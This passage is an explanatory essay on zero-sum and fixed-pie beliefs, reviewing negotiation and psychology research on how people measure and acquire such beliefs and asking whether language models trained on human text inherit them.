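# Do Language Models Inherit Zero-Sum Assumptions from Human Text?

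## What is a zero-sum assumption, and when is it a mistake?

In a zero-sum situation, the parties' gains and losses always add up to the same total, so one side can gain only if another loses. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Poker is zero-sum because whatever one player wins, others lose. Friendship, most trade and most shared work are not zero-sum, because the people involved can end up with more in total than they had before. People often assume these situations are zero-sum anyway, a mistake psychologists have studied in negotiators, students and voters.

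Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote. If that text is full of the zero-sum assumption that one side's gain is another's loss, the models may have picked it up. This would matter most where models bargain, divide resources or work in teams. But much behaviour that looks zero-sum has some other cause, so it is easy to misjudge whether a model has inherited the assumption.

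### Fixed totals and growing totals

Take two parties, A and B, and write A(d) and B(d) for what a deal d is worth to each. The situation is zero-sum if, for some fixed number c,

A(d) + B(d) = c for every possible deal d.

Strictly speaking, this is a constant-sum situation, and zero-sum is the case where the constant c is 0. The two differ only in the baseline used to measure each side's result. Two children sharing a cake always have one cake between them, but if we count how far each child's slice is above or below half a cake, the two results add up to zero.

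The opposite case needs one more idea. A party's walk-away value is what it gets if the talks fail. Negotiation manuals call the option behind it the BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement"; a job candidate with a second offer in hand has a good one. Call the two walk-away values a and b. The joint gain from a deal is the total value it creates beyond them:

J(d) = [A(d) − a] + [B(d) − b].

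A situation is positive-sum if some deals create more than others, that is, if

J(d′) > J(d) for some pair of deals d and d′,

where d′ leaves neither party below its walk-away value. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a set of business-school negotiation exercises adapted for language models, use essentially these definitions. Their zero-sum exercises involve a single price. Their positive-sum ones include a job offer, where recruiter and candidate must settle salary, start date, location and benefits together.

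### Ten points or sixteen

Suppose A and B have to divide two issues, X and Y. For A, X is worth 8 points and Y is worth 2. For B, X is worth 2 points and Y is worth 8. Half of an issue is worth half its points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

| Deal | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each issue split in half | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| X to A, Y to B | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Y to A, X to B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
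| Everything to A | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The half-and-half split is fair, but it gives the two sides 6 fewer points in total than they could get. If A trades its half of Y, worth 1 point to A, for B's half of X, worth 4 points to A, then A goes from 5 points to 8. B also gains 3 points, because its valuations are the reverse of A's. In this kind of trade across issues, which negotiation researchers call logrolling, each side gives up what it values less in return for what it values more.

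A negotiator can miss this trade because A knows its own values but has to guess B's. Under the fixed-pie assumption, the belief that the other side's interests are directly opposed to one's own on every issue, A assumes that B also cares most about X. If B did value X at 8 and Y at 2, every division would total 10 points and no proposal could add anything. Offering Y in exchange for X would look to A like asking B to give up 8 points for 2, so A never suggests it. B assumes that A cares most about Y, so B never suggests the trade either. They bargain over shares, settle on an even split and get 5 points each.

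The talks will even seem to confirm their assumption. Suppose A gets the same fraction f of both issues. A then has 10f points and B has 10(1 − f), so the total is always 10. If they haggle only over f, they really are in a zero-sum contest, but only because they never discuss the issues separately.

*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies in which most people entered negotiations expecting their interests to be completely opposed to the other side's. They learned most of what contradicted this in the first few minutes, and those who learned it early earned more than those who learned it late. *Unfixing the Fixed Pie* (De Dreu, Koole and Steinel, 2000) starts from the same pattern, in which negotiators who don't revise the assumption during the talks are unlikely to reach deals like the 16-point one. The assumption is therefore a starting guess that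 people can correct if something prompts them to ask what the other side wants.

The classic illustration is a story from a 1925 lecture by the management theorist Mary Parker Follett, retold in *Integrative Negotiation* (Chang, Hwang and Krasa, 2024). Two sisters both need the only orange in the house, so they cut it in half. Afterwards they find out that one wanted just the peel and the other just the juice.

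Most real cases are partly zero-sum and partly positive-sum. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a bargaining game used with language models in which two agents divide three books, a hat and two balls. One agent values each book and each ball at 2 points and the hat at nothing. The other values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. The first agent should get the books and the second the hat, which gives each of them 6 points. The balls are worth the same to both, so every ball one agent takes is a loss to the other. The best total is 16 points however the agents split the balls, and 4 of those points are a zero-sum contest within a positive-sum game.

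The parties' interests don't coincide in the first example either, because A would rather have everything, for 10 points, than the 8 it gets from the trade. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) use a pizza to illustrate three cases in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*. Two hungry people dividing the slices have opposed interests. If both like cheese, they have the same interest in how much cheese the pizza has. If one is hungrier and the other cares more about a thick crust, they can trade slices for crust. Someone who makes the fixed-pie assumption treats all three cases as if the interests were opposed.

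People can miss shared interests too. Thompson and Hastie found that many negotiators failed to notice when both sides wanted exactly the same thing, and settled for something worse. This error appeared unrelated to the fixed-pie error, so a test that detects one may miss the other.

### When the total really is fixed

The zero-sum assumption is sometimes correct. Suppose a seller can get $100 for a bicycle elsewhere and a buyer would otherwise pay $140 for the same model. At a price of $115, the seller gains $15 and the buyer $25. At $130, the seller gains $30 and the buyer $10. The gains always total $40, so the buyer is right to treat each extra dollar in the price as a loss. Majer, Barth and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving Conflicts Between People and Over Time in the Transformation Toward Sustainability*, note that in a zero-sum negotiation a compromise is the best solution for both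 parties. A compromise is a poor solution when the parties have different priorities and could have traded concessions.

Although the price is zero-sum, the sale as a whole is not, because without it the two of them lose the whole 40. Someone who concludes from the haggling that one of them must come out of the sale worse off has made a different mistake, called win-win denial, the failure to see that a voluntary exchange can leave both sides better off.

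*The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, a research review by Davidai and Tepper (2023), defines a zero-sum belief as a subjective one that a person holds independently of how resources are actually distributed. Whether the belief is right depends on the real payoffs. *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* (Gavrilets and Seabright, 2025) models a world that switches between zero-sum and positive-sum states. Some agents sometimes mistake a positive-sum state for a zero-sum one, and others sometimes make the opposite mistake. When agents meet at random and both kinds err equally often, those biased towards seeing zero-sum states get higher payoffs if the world is zero-sum more than half the time, and lower payoffs if it is positive-sum more than half the time.

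The psychologist Patricia Andrews Fearon thinks mistaken zero-sum assumptions are very common. In *New research*, an interview on the website of the University of British Columbia's psychology department, she says she has rarely if ever met a real-world zero-sum belief that she couldn't reappraise as non-zero-sum in its wider context. That seems too strong for haggling between strangers who will never meet again, but it fairly describes dealings between colleagues, neighbours and trading partners.

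### Wanting to win is something else

A competitive aim is the wish to end up ahead of others, even if it leaves one worse off. Someone can have this preference and still understand the payoffs accurately. If A in the earlier example cares only about beating B, A may know about the 8-and-8 deal but turn it down because it leaves them level, and hold out for a 6-and-4 split with a total of 10. An observer who saw only the final deal could not tell this A from one who had never noticed the 8-and-8 deal.

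Niella, Stier-Moses and Sigman (2016), in *Nudging Cooperation in a Crowd Experiment*, point out that people take pleasure in beating a rival even when no money is at stake. They distinguish this pleasure from the false belief that resources are fixed, and from a lack of trust, which can also stop people from cooperating.

People can also hold a zero-sum belief without wanting to compete. In the UBC interview, Andrews Fearon describes the zero-sum mindset as a belief about how rewards work, and competitiveness as a motive. In her data, people with the mindset are more willing to use cut-throat tactics, but also more inclined to avoid competitions altogether. This avoidance would be odd if they loved to compete, but it makes sense if they expect every contest to do harm.

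If the total really is 10, settling for 10 points needs no explanation. Otherwise, the person may hold a false belief, have a competitive aim, or lack skill, and distinguishing these reasons takes experiments designed for that purpose.

### Why defection is weak evidence

Researchers often study cooperation using social dilemmas, situations in which each party does better by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without consulting, whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

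The players' combined points can total 6, 5 or 2, so the game is not zero-sum. Yet a player who understands the rules and cares only about their own points has a reason to defect, because defecting earns them 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. They can reason this way without any false belief. The game is a *dilemma* only for someone who sees that mutual cooperation would be better for both players than mutual defection.

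Distrust can also be mistaken for a zero-sum assumption in the stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. The stag is better for both, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. A hunter who chooses the rabbit may only doubt that the other will go for the stag.

Nalis, Schütz and Pastukhov (2018) point out in *The Bamberg Trucking Game* that in games like these, players can see the cooperative option, and the experiment measures whether they choose it. A zero-sum belief concerns whether people see such an option at all. A person with that belief may well defect, but defection is just as consistent with ordinary self-interest or caution. The same is true when a language model defects.

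### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable values, often billions of them. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and a training algorithm slightly adjusts the values to raise the probability of the one that actually comes next. Repeating this a vast number of times produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly. Given the opening "If immigrants get richer, people born here get", it will assign some probability to "poorer" and some to "richer too", depending on how people tend to finish such sentences.

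A base model can be an awkward assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions. In post-training, developers turn it into something like the familiar chatbot by training it further on examples of good answers, human judgements about which of two answers is better, and rewards for completing tasks. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on chosen data or rewards. Outside researchers also use it to test whether they can add a tendency to a model or remove one.

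The prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it, including the question, any instructions or assigned role, and the conversation so far. It doesn't change the model's stored values, but it can change the output a great deal. Davidson and colleagues attribute part of this effect to the training text having many different authors, so a model's performance often depends on which persona it is imitating. As a precaution in their negotiation games, they described each model only as a representative of its party, removed any mention of gender, and had every model play both sides. A prompt that describes a battle with a tough opponent could easily produce hard bargaining that a neutral prompt would not, which is a reason to distrust any result based on a single wording.

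### Three claims in one question

To say that language models inherit zero-sum assumptions from human text is to make three claims, and each could fail without the others.

Language models can inherit zero-sum assumptions from human text only if the text carries them. People hold zero-sum beliefs, but this doesn't establish that their writing carries those beliefs, because what people write is an unrepresentative sample of what they think. Libraries and websites contain complaints about foreigners taking jobs, but they also contain economics textbooks and negotiation guides that tell the story of two people who split an orange when one wanted only the fruit and the other only the peel.

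Another claim is that models absorb the zero-sum assumption. They surely do in a weak sense, since a model that predicts human writing well has to predict zero-sum remarks where people make them. The stronger and more interesting claim is that the assumption becomes a default that operates even when nobody in the prompt has voiced it, and that it survives post-training. There is some evidence that training text can have similar effects. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compared models trained towards a negative or a positive belief about worth, connection or competence. Across three model families, the models trained towards a negative belief expected negative treatment more often, by about 8 to 15 percentage points. But this was concentrated training on chosen material, and none of the beliefs was about zero-sum situations. The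 result makes absorption plausible but doesn't show that the ordinary mixture of human writing produces it.

The last claim is that the assumption affects what models do. A model could agree with a zero-sum statement and still easily find the 16-point deal, or reject the statement and settle for 10. Settling for 10 may also have causes unrelated to human text, such as poor arithmetic or training that rewarded the model for beating an opponent.

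## How are zero-sum beliefs measured in people?

People can say one thing about zero-sum situations and do another in them, so findings depend on the method researchers use. Some researchers ask people whether they agree with general statements about life. Others describe a purchase and ask who came out ahead, or ask negotiators to guess what the other side wants. These methods measure different things and produce very different estimates of how common zero-sum beliefs are.

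### Eight statements about winners and losers

The psychologists Joanna Różycka-Tran, Paweł Boski and Bogdan Wojciszke published the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale in 2015. Dolan (2015) reports in *Belief in a zero-sum game* that they developed it with more than 1,000 people in Poland, then gave it to about 6,000 more in 37 nations to check that the belief wasn't specific to Poland. People rate their agreement with eight statements, and stronger agreement gives a higher score.

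*A Warrior Society*, a later study with data from 30 countries, used the scale in 20 translations and estimated how closely each of the eight statements tracks what they all have in common. This estimate, called a loading, would be 1 for a perfect match. Its square is the share of the variation in people's answers that the common belief accounts for. Five of the statements show the range of loadings.

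| Statement | Loading | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Life is so devised that when somebody gains, others have to lose | 0.81 | 66% |
| If someone gets richer it means that someone else gets poorer | 0.78 | 61% |
| The wealth of a few is acquired at the expense of many | 0.61 | 37% |
| When someone does much for others he or she loses | 0.54 | 29% |
| In most situations interests of different people are inconsistent | 0.50 | 25% |

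The statements with the highest loadings come close to defining a zero-sum situation, but the others are looser. Someone can think that people's interests usually conflict, or that others take advantage of generous people, without thinking that gains and losses always cancel out. The statement about the wealth of a few may even fairly describe a country whose rulers steal from it. A high score therefore shows that a person sees social life as antagonistic, but not that the person is wrong or would miss a good trade.

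In the 2015 data, people with higher scores tended to have less trust in others, lower self-esteem and a lower social class. Average scores were higher in poorer countries. They were also higher in collectivist countries than in individualist ones, which surprised the researchers. The researchers suggested that the belief comforts people by letting them blame their failures on others' success, but gives them no similarly comforting explanation of their own successes. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit the possibility that people with hard lives learn to expect others to win at their expense.

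Comparisons between countries only make sense if the scale measures the same thing in each. Różycka-Tran, Alessandri and colleagues (2018) tested this with 11,368 people in 43 countries in *A test of construct isomorphism of the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game*. The answers had the same structure whether the researchers compared individuals or whole countries, and they again found the links with national income and collectivism. This is good evidence that the scale works for comparing countries, but weaker evidence about whole populations. The 37-nation work used student samples, as Boski, Różycka and Wojciszke note in *Wiara w gre o sumie zerowej jako aksjomat spoleczny*, and students may differ from other people more in some countries than in others.

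The scale also has a simpler flaw. Agreeing with an item always raises the zero-sum score, so a person who tends to agree with whatever they read will score high regardless of what they think.

### The zero-sum mindset scale

Three of the eight statements are about getting richer or poorer. In *Zero-sum mindset and its discontents*, Andrews Fearon, Götz and colleagues (2021) suspected that these measured a separate belief, and tested this on 821 US residents. Participants agreed with the economic statements much more than with the general ones, by 0.83 standard deviations. A statistical model that assumed a single underlying belief fitted their answers badly, but one that assumed two fitted well.

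In *The Zero-Sum Mindset*, Andrews Fearon and Götz found an even wider gap among 278 people in Italy. Average ratings ranged from 1.8 to 2.7 across the general statements and from 3.8 to 5.1 across the economic ones. Many people evidently think that the rich get rich at others' expense but don't think that one person's success is usually another's failure. A questionnaire that mixes the two kinds of statement can make people who hold zero-sum beliefs only about wealth appear to hold them about life in general.

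For their own scale, the researchers kept the five general statements, slightly reworded, and left out the economic ones. They added two statements that express the opposite view, such as "One person's success is not another person's failure". People rate all seven from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and disagreeing with the two opposite statements counts towards a zero-sum mindset. This partly corrects for people who agree with everything.

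Answers to the seven statements are consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.85 out of a possible 1. Scores are also fairly stable over time. Andrews Fearon and Götz measured 1,898 people more than once, at intervals from five days to nine months, and the agreement between a person's scores was between 0.77 and 0.83, where 1 would mean no change. The scale therefore measures something more lasting than a person's mood that day.

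The researchers deliberately chose reversed statements that deny life is zero-sum without asserting that it is positive-sum. When they tried statements such as "What helps one person usually benefits others as well", the answers formed a separate group, only loosely opposed to the zero-sum ones. People may reject the idea that one person's gain is another's loss because they think most people's fortunes are largely unrelated. A low score on the mindset scale is therefore not evidence that someone expects joint gains or would look for them.

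Andrews Fearon and Götz also checked whether the scale only measures a belief that resources are scarce. A person might believe that resources are scarce but could grow, which is a reason to cooperate, or that the amount is fixed, which is a reason to compete. Mindset scores correlated with both beliefs, but after the researchers controlled for the overlap between the two, only the belief in a fixed amount was still associated with the scores, as expected if the scale measures zero-sum belief.

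It is harder to tell what people have in mind when they rate such broad statements. In a pilot survey of 103 US residents, only 4% thought of success mainly as wealth, while 27% chose happiness. When asked to explain their ratings, people with high and low scores drew on the same areas of life, including politics, sport and economics, but noticed different things about them. One low scorer described trade as a deal in which both people gain, while a high scorer wrote that "Capitalism is all about crushing the poor". Both may have been thinking of real examples, and a general statement about life has no correct answer to check their ratings against.

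Researchers can avoid this problem by describing a situation in which the payoffs are known. Andrews Fearon and Götz asked people to imagine running a race to qualify for a marathon, when a runner just ahead throws a paper cup that nearly trips them. In one version, only the top three runners qualify, so the other runner gains from slowing them down. In the other, everyone who beats a set time qualifies, so the other runner gains nothing. Participants rated whether the runner threw the cup on purpose. Anyone who sees sabotage in the second race is assuming a conflict that the rules don't create. In the UBC Psychology interview, Andrews Fearon says that people with stronger zero-sum mindsets perceive hostility where it may not exist.

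The 821 US residents showed a similar tendency in a quicker task. They saw short sentences such as "Someone bumps into you", each followed by a word such as "accidental" or "aggressive", and said whether the two were related. People whose mindset scores were one standard deviation higher scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on hostile interpretation. The link is modest and could run in either direction, since people who often face hostility have some reason to conclude that life is a contest.

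### Can people get rich only at others' expense?

The World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, covers the economic belief with a single question. People place themselves on a ten-point scale between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone". Researchers often use the answers as a measure of zero-sum thinking because the survey reaches large national samples, including many people who would never take part in a psychology experiment.

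The item is still only one question about one subject. If economic and general zero-sum beliefs are as separate as they appear in the US and Italian answers, a country could score as strongly zero-sum on this item but not on the mindset scale. Researchers also can't check a person's answer against their answers to similar questions, as they can with a longer questionnaire.

The item also puts zero-sum and positive-sum beliefs at opposite ends of one scale, even though a person can hold both. Someone might think that wealth can grow but that most of today's billionaires took theirs from other people. That person has to pick a number in the middle, just like someone who has never thought about the question.

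Other economic questionnaires have items that people can agree with without holding zero-sum beliefs. A 2017 questionnaire by the management researchers Nina Sirola and Marko Pitesa includes the statement "Not everyone can be wealthy". People could agree because they think wealth is fixed, because they think some people are unlucky, or because being wealthy means having more than others.

### Who gains when Sally buys a shirt?

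*Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, a conference paper by Samuel Johnson, Jiewen Zhang and Frank Keil (2018), reports a study that used specific exchanges instead of general statements. Participants read descriptions of 12 everyday exchanges: four purchases of goods, four purchases of services such as haircuts, and four swaps, such as a bottle of soy sauce for a bottle of vinegar. In one purchase, Sally pays Tony $30 for a shirt at his clothing store. Participants rated how well off each party was after the exchange on a scale from −5 (worse than before) through 0 (same as before) to 5 (better than before). The researchers recruited 100 people online and kept 86 after excluding those who failed check questions.

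Economists expect both parties to gain from a voluntary exchange. If Sally buys a shirt from Tony for $30, she must want the shirt more than the money, and he must want the money more than the shirt. In *The Psychology of Win–Win Denial*, an article for *Skeptic*, Tupy (2026) reports that 94.2% of participants nevertheless thought at least one transaction left someone worse off, and that participants judged only 55.4% of the purchases good for both sides.

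The 55.4% figure is correct, and is the average over the eight purchases in the supplement to the full paper, Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2021), *Win–win denial*. The 94.2% figure is also correct, but Tupy overstates what it shows. It is the share of participants who thought that at least one person *failed to gain*. Participants rated 24 parties across 12 exchanges, and a single rating of 0, meaning that a buyer or trader was exactly as well off as before, was enough to put a participant in that group.

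This difference also separates win-win denial from zero-sum thinking. A participant who rates Tony at +3 and Sally at 0 has denied that both gained, but has not made a zero-sum judgement, because Sally lost nothing. Ratings of +3 and −3 are zero-sum, because one person gains what the other loses. If both get 0, the ratings add up to zero, but nobody has gained or lost. How common the mistake looks depends heavily on which of these patterns the researcher counts. The figures below come from the conference paper and from the supplement to *Win–Win Denial*.

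| What counts | Purchases | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| At least one party doesn't gain | 45% | 70% |
| One party gains and the other loses | 30% | 22% |
| The two ratings add up to zero or less | 19% | 53% |

For purchases, the middle row counts only cases in which the seller gained and the buyer lost. The rate for purchases therefore ranges from 19% to 45% depending on which cases are counted, even though the participants and their ratings are the same. The rate for swaps is highest when the count includes cases in which nobody gains, because participants gave both traders a 0 in 37% of swaps. Someone who thinks that trading a Burger King hamburger for a McDonald's one makes no difference to either trader isn't claiming that one gains at the other's expense.

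Participants judged on average that the buyer had lost in 2.5 of eight purchases and the seller in 0.5. Johnson and colleagues attribute this difference partly to people confusing money with wealth. The seller ends up with money and the buyer gives it up, and people overlook the value of what the buyer gets. A belief that every exchange has a winner and a loser would not by itself explain why participants saw the buyer lose so much more often.

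Participants might have taken "better off" to mean "richer", which would make their answers correct. To test this, the researchers asked instead whether each person had "benefited". The share of purchases in which participants said the buyer lost fell from about 32% to 15%, but they still said this much more often of buyers than of sellers. In another experiment, the researchers explained that "better off" included pleasure, health and convenience, and excluded anyone who failed to apply this definition to practice cases. The results were similar to the original ones, so wording explains only part of the effect.

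Adding that Sally bought the shirt because she wanted it, which should be obvious anyway, had a much larger effect. The share of participants who gave at least one exchange a total of zero or less fell from 88% to 39%. More specific reasons, such as that Sally loves Taylor Swift, who once wore a similar shirt, did no better, at 41%. It seems that many people just don't think about why the shopper is buying, rather than firmly believing that shoppers lose.

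Yet some of the denial remains even when people think about what the buyer prefers. The researchers asked participants whether the buyer preferred the good or the money, then had them rate how the buyer had done. The analysis included only people who correctly said that buyers preferred what they bought. They still judged that the buyer had lost in 26% of purchases, compared with 42% when they hadn't stated the preference first.

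How big an error this is depends on the standard. According to the working paper, quoted at length in the blog post *Win-Win Denial: The Empirical Psychology*, all or nearly all the exchanges should count as win-win, so any large shortfall is a mistake. That standard is fair for what buyers expect, but people sometimes regret purchases, and participants aren't told whether the shirt fitted. A 0 on an 11-point scale also seems reasonable for swapping a pencil for an eraser. The comparisons between versions are therefore more informative than the overall rates, because adding a sentence about Sally's reasons shouldn't change the answer of anyone who had already considered them.

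### Guessing the other side's payoffs

Judging a stranger's shopping also differs somewhat from bargaining for oneself. To measure the fixed-pie assumption, negotiation researchers give each negotiator a table of what every possible outcome is worth to them, and ask them to estimate the other side's table. The researchers wrote both tables, so they can compare each estimate with the actual values.

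In the earlier two-issue example, if A makes the fixed-pie assumption, A will fill in B's table with A's own numbers, 8 for X and 2 for Y. B's real values are the reverse, so the estimate is off by 6 points on each issue, for a total error of 12. If A changes the estimate to 4 for X and 6 for Y after a few minutes of talking, the total error drops to 4, and A now has a reason to offer Y in exchange for X. Asking for the estimate repeatedly during the talks shows when a negotiator learns the other side's values.

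Thompson and Hastie measured accuracy in this way and related it to what negotiators earned. Their companion chapter, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, adds evidence from rating scales and from negotiators who thought aloud. All three kinds of evidence suggested that negotiators started the talks with the same assumption. This agreement matters because each method has a different weakness. For example, filling in a table may make people think about the other side's interests for the first time, but making spontaneous remarks doesn't.

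The clearest figure comes from an eight-issue negotiation simulation by Leigh Thompson, described in *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003). Both sides wanted exactly the same result on two of the issues, yet 39% of pairs failed to agree on that result for at least one of them. Bazerman adds that even pairs who did agree on it often thought they had beaten the other side. A researcher who looked only at the final deal would have missed that false belief.

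Taking part in a negotiation seems to make people worse at noticing compatible interests. *They saw a negotiation* reports that neutral observers were more likely to notice them than the negotiators were. Greater involvement made observers who took a side less accurate and neutral observers more accurate. If the error came only from a general belief that life is zero-sum, it would be strange for it to depend so much on a person's role.

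The timing of the question matters too. Before the talks, a negotiator who estimates that the opponent's values mirror their own shows a sign of the fixed-pie assumption. After the talks, a negotiator may instead be guessing that a deal both sides accepted was worth about the same to each, which could be badly wrong but isn't the fixed-pie assumption. Even a well-timed estimate covers only one opponent and one set of issues, so it doesn't show what the negotiator thinks of trade or immigration.

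Researchers can also measure the assumption indirectly by changing who people think made an offer. Bazerman recounts a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked Americans about a nuclear arms reduction proposal. When the interviewer attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it strongly favoured the Soviet Union. When the interviewer implied that it came from President Reagan, 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union. Respondents may have assumed that whatever is good for the other side is bad for theirs, but they may equally have suspected that Gorbachev knew something they didn't, so the result can't separate a zero-sum belief from distrust.

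### One belief or many?

All these instruments would be interchangeable if people had a single zero-sum outlook and applied it to everything. Some evidence suggests that such an outlook exists. The mindset scores are stable, and Andrews Fearon and Götz found that these scores predicted zero-sum beliefs about particular pairs of groups to a similar degree in the United States, India and Pakistan. A person who scored one standard deviation higher on the mindset scale scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on the specific belief, after allowing for personality and background. Davidai and Tepper also cite a working paper that found robust correlations between zero-sum beliefs about trade, immigration and race.

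A third of a standard deviation still leaves a lot unexplained, and much of the rest seems to depend on the topic. Davidai and Tepper list separate lines of research on more than a dozen topics, with different measures for different topics. Some measures are agree-or-disagree statements, such as "A stronger Chinese economy means a weaker US economy". Others are tasks, such as one in which students look at the grades a class has received so far and predict the next one. They expect a lower grade if many high grades have already been given, as if the teacher had a limited supply.

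In six studies with 3,223 people, cited in the Washington Examiner's *The Left must quit its zero-sum thinking* (2026), Shai Davidai and Martino Ongis tested whether liberals or conservatives think more in zero-sum terms. They found that both do so "when it benefits them". Conservatives saw zero-sum conflict when someone was challenging the existing order, and liberals saw it when someone was defending that order. In examples from Davidai and Tepper's review, conservatives agree more that immigrants get richer at the expense of citizens, and liberals agree more that higher business profits hurt wages. A questionnaire about only immigration or only profits would therefore make zero-sum thinking look like a trait of one political side.

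Other instruments fit this pattern. *Zero-sum social identity, not zero-sum economic beliefs, explain voting preference*, a study of the 2024 US presidential election, found that supporters of different parties agreed with zero-sum economic statements at similar rates but differed clearly on statements about social groups. When Johnson and colleagues pooled 1,188 people from their exchange experiments, political views didn't predict who denied that both sides of an exchange gain. An exchange like Sally and Tony's, over a shirt, has no obvious connection to party politics, so people on the left and right had little reason to think that either trader lost.

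People are also selective about direction. A consistent zero-sum belief would apply both ways, but Davidai and Tepper report that people tend to believe that other countries gain at the expense of their own, and not that their own gains at the expense of others. They also report that people more readily accept that the powerful gain at the expense of the weak than the reverse. Someone who accepts only one direction is expressing a grievance or a fear more than a belief about fixed totals. Researchers need mirrored statements to distinguish the two. Andrews Fearon and Götz used such statements in their work on group conflict, asking participants to rate both whether what is good for the other group harms their own and whether what is good for their own group harms the other.

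General and specific zero-sum beliefs can also change separately. In research that Davidai and Tepper describe, men who perceived discrimination against men became more convinced that women gain at men's expense, but no more convinced that society in general is zero-sum. *Zero-sum beliefs and the avoidance of political conversations* similarly treats the belief that politics is zero-sum as one that changes with people's surroundings. Most likely, people differ somewhat in their general tendency toward zero-sum thinking, and their position and interests largely determine which issues they apply it to.

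This makes it hard to say what a language model would inherit. Its training text includes one side's complaints about immigrants and the other side's complaints about profits. A model that had learned both might agree with each without having a general view that one group's gain is another's loss. People also misjudge how common zero-sum beliefs are among others. Across 12 studies with 2,615 participants, *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025) found that people consistently think others hold stronger zero-sum beliefs than they do. Text about other people's motives could therefore make these beliefs look more common than they appear in the questionnaires.

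## Where do people's zero-sum beliefs come from, and could text pass them on?

Some explanations attribute zero-sum beliefs to experiences such as poverty or a recession. Others attribute them to intuitions that humans may have evolved, or to what people hear and read. A language model doesn't live through hardship or inherit evolved intuitions, so if hardship causes zero-sum beliefs, a model can get them only from what people write about hardship.

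### The image of limited good

An early explanation is that the belief is often correct. In *Peasant Society and the Image of Limited Good* (1965), the anthropologist George Foster drew on his work in Tzintzuntzan, in rural Mexico, to argue that peasants see the good things in life as existing in fixed amounts, so that anyone who gets ahead must do so at someone else's expense. He used the idea to explain attitudes to wealth, friendship, love, health and honour. About wealth, he thought that a peasant who reasoned this way was "usually very near the truth", because land was limited and working harder did little to increase what a village produced.

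The belief does harm when people apply it to situations where the total can grow. Foster thought it made peasants unwilling to join cooperative projects, even ones that might have benefited them. Sirola and Pitesa (2017), in *Economic downturns undermine workplace helping by promoting a zero-sum construal of success*, asked whether something similar happens in modern workplaces when the economy does badly.

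### Recessions, and an article about one

The researchers began with the World Values Survey question about whether people can get rich only at others' expense, using answers from 59,694 people in 51 countries between 1995 and 2012. Answers were more zero-sum where unemployment was higher. An unemployment rate ten percentage points higher was associated with answers about half a point more zero-sum on the ten-point scale. The link held when they measured each country against its own average, and when they used economic growth instead of unemployment. Unemployment predicted the answers better than income, education or religion did, but all the factors together explained only 1.4% of the variation.

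A survey can't show that the economy caused the answers, so Sirola and Pitesa also ran experiments. They gave 231 US employees an article of about 500 words on the state of the US economy. Half read a version describing a downturn and half read one describing an upturn, both based on real facts. Those who read about a downturn agreed more with zero-sum statements about work and wealth, averaging 3.48 on a five-point scale against 3.18 for the others, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. The article had no clear effect on their mood. A second experiment, with 212 employees, produced a shift of similar size.

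Participants in the first experiment also imagined noticing that a colleague had misunderstood an assignment. Every good proposal would earn a bonus, so correcting the colleague would not reduce their own chance of getting one. Of those who had read about an upturn, 83% said they would help, compared with 67% of those who had read about a downturn.

So a short text can strengthen zero-sum beliefs in people, at least for a few minutes. Part of the shift may be sensible, since in an economy that isn't growing, one person getting a good job more often means one fewer for everyone else, but leaving the colleague to fail is harder to defend. Because the treatment is only an article, researchers could put it into a model's prompt word for word. This would show how the model responds to bad economic news, but not what it absorbed in training.

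### Age and perceived scarcity

Zero-sum beliefs also vary with age. Vazquez-Olivieri and Kricheli-Katz (2025), in *Zero-Sum Beliefs Across Age and Generations*, compared younger and older people in four experiments with 2,473 participants. In the first, 337 people aged 18 to 30 and 331 people aged 65 to 80 rated their agreement with the eight statements of the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale from 1 to 7. The younger group averaged 4.39 and the older group 3.52. The gap was 0.88 standard deviations, about twice the effect of the downturn article, and the younger group agreed more with all eight statements.

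Participants also read about a company that rates each employee against expectations and rewards high ratings. Everyone could get a high rating under these rules, but the younger group was still more inclined to call the system zero-sum. In the experiments, part of the age difference was explained by older people thinking more positively and seeing resources as less scarce.

Today's young people might hold stronger zero-sum beliefs because they are young, or because of when they were born. To separate the two, Vazquez-Olivieri and Kricheli-Katz compared World Values Survey answers from 207,171 people, collected at two points two decades apart. They found that both age and generation mattered. Zero-sum beliefs weakened as people aged, and today's older generation holds weaker ones than today's younger generation.

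### Four generations of family history

Generations may differ in their zero-sum beliefs partly because they grew up in different economies. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility, along with much older family experiences, in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*. They surveyed about 20,400 US residents online between October 2020 and July 2023. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

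| Topic | The statement, in brief | Party whose supporters agree more |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic groups | If one ethnic group gets richer, other groups generally pay for it | Democrats |
| Citizenship | If non-citizens do better, citizens generally pay for it | Republicans |
| Trade | If one country makes more money, the other generally makes less | Democrats |
| Income | If one income class gets wealthier, other classes usually pay for it | Democrats |

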